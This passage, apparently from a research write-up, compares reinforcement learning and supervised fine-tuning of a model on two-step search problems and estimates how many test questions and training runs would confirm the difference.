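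The evidence that RL beat SFT is stronger. On two-step searches, the RL model solved nine problems that the SFT model did not, and the SFT model solved one that the RL model did not. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. SFT had reduced the number of different search sequences to 14.7 per question, so the SFT model's extra attempts often repeated the same searches. The demonstrations covered only 200 problems, and more varied demonstrations might have prevented this repetition.

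If RL changes 5% of answers to two-step questions from wrong to right and 1% from right to wrong, a test would need about 300 two-step questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also need several training runs to show that the gain does not depend on one random seed.
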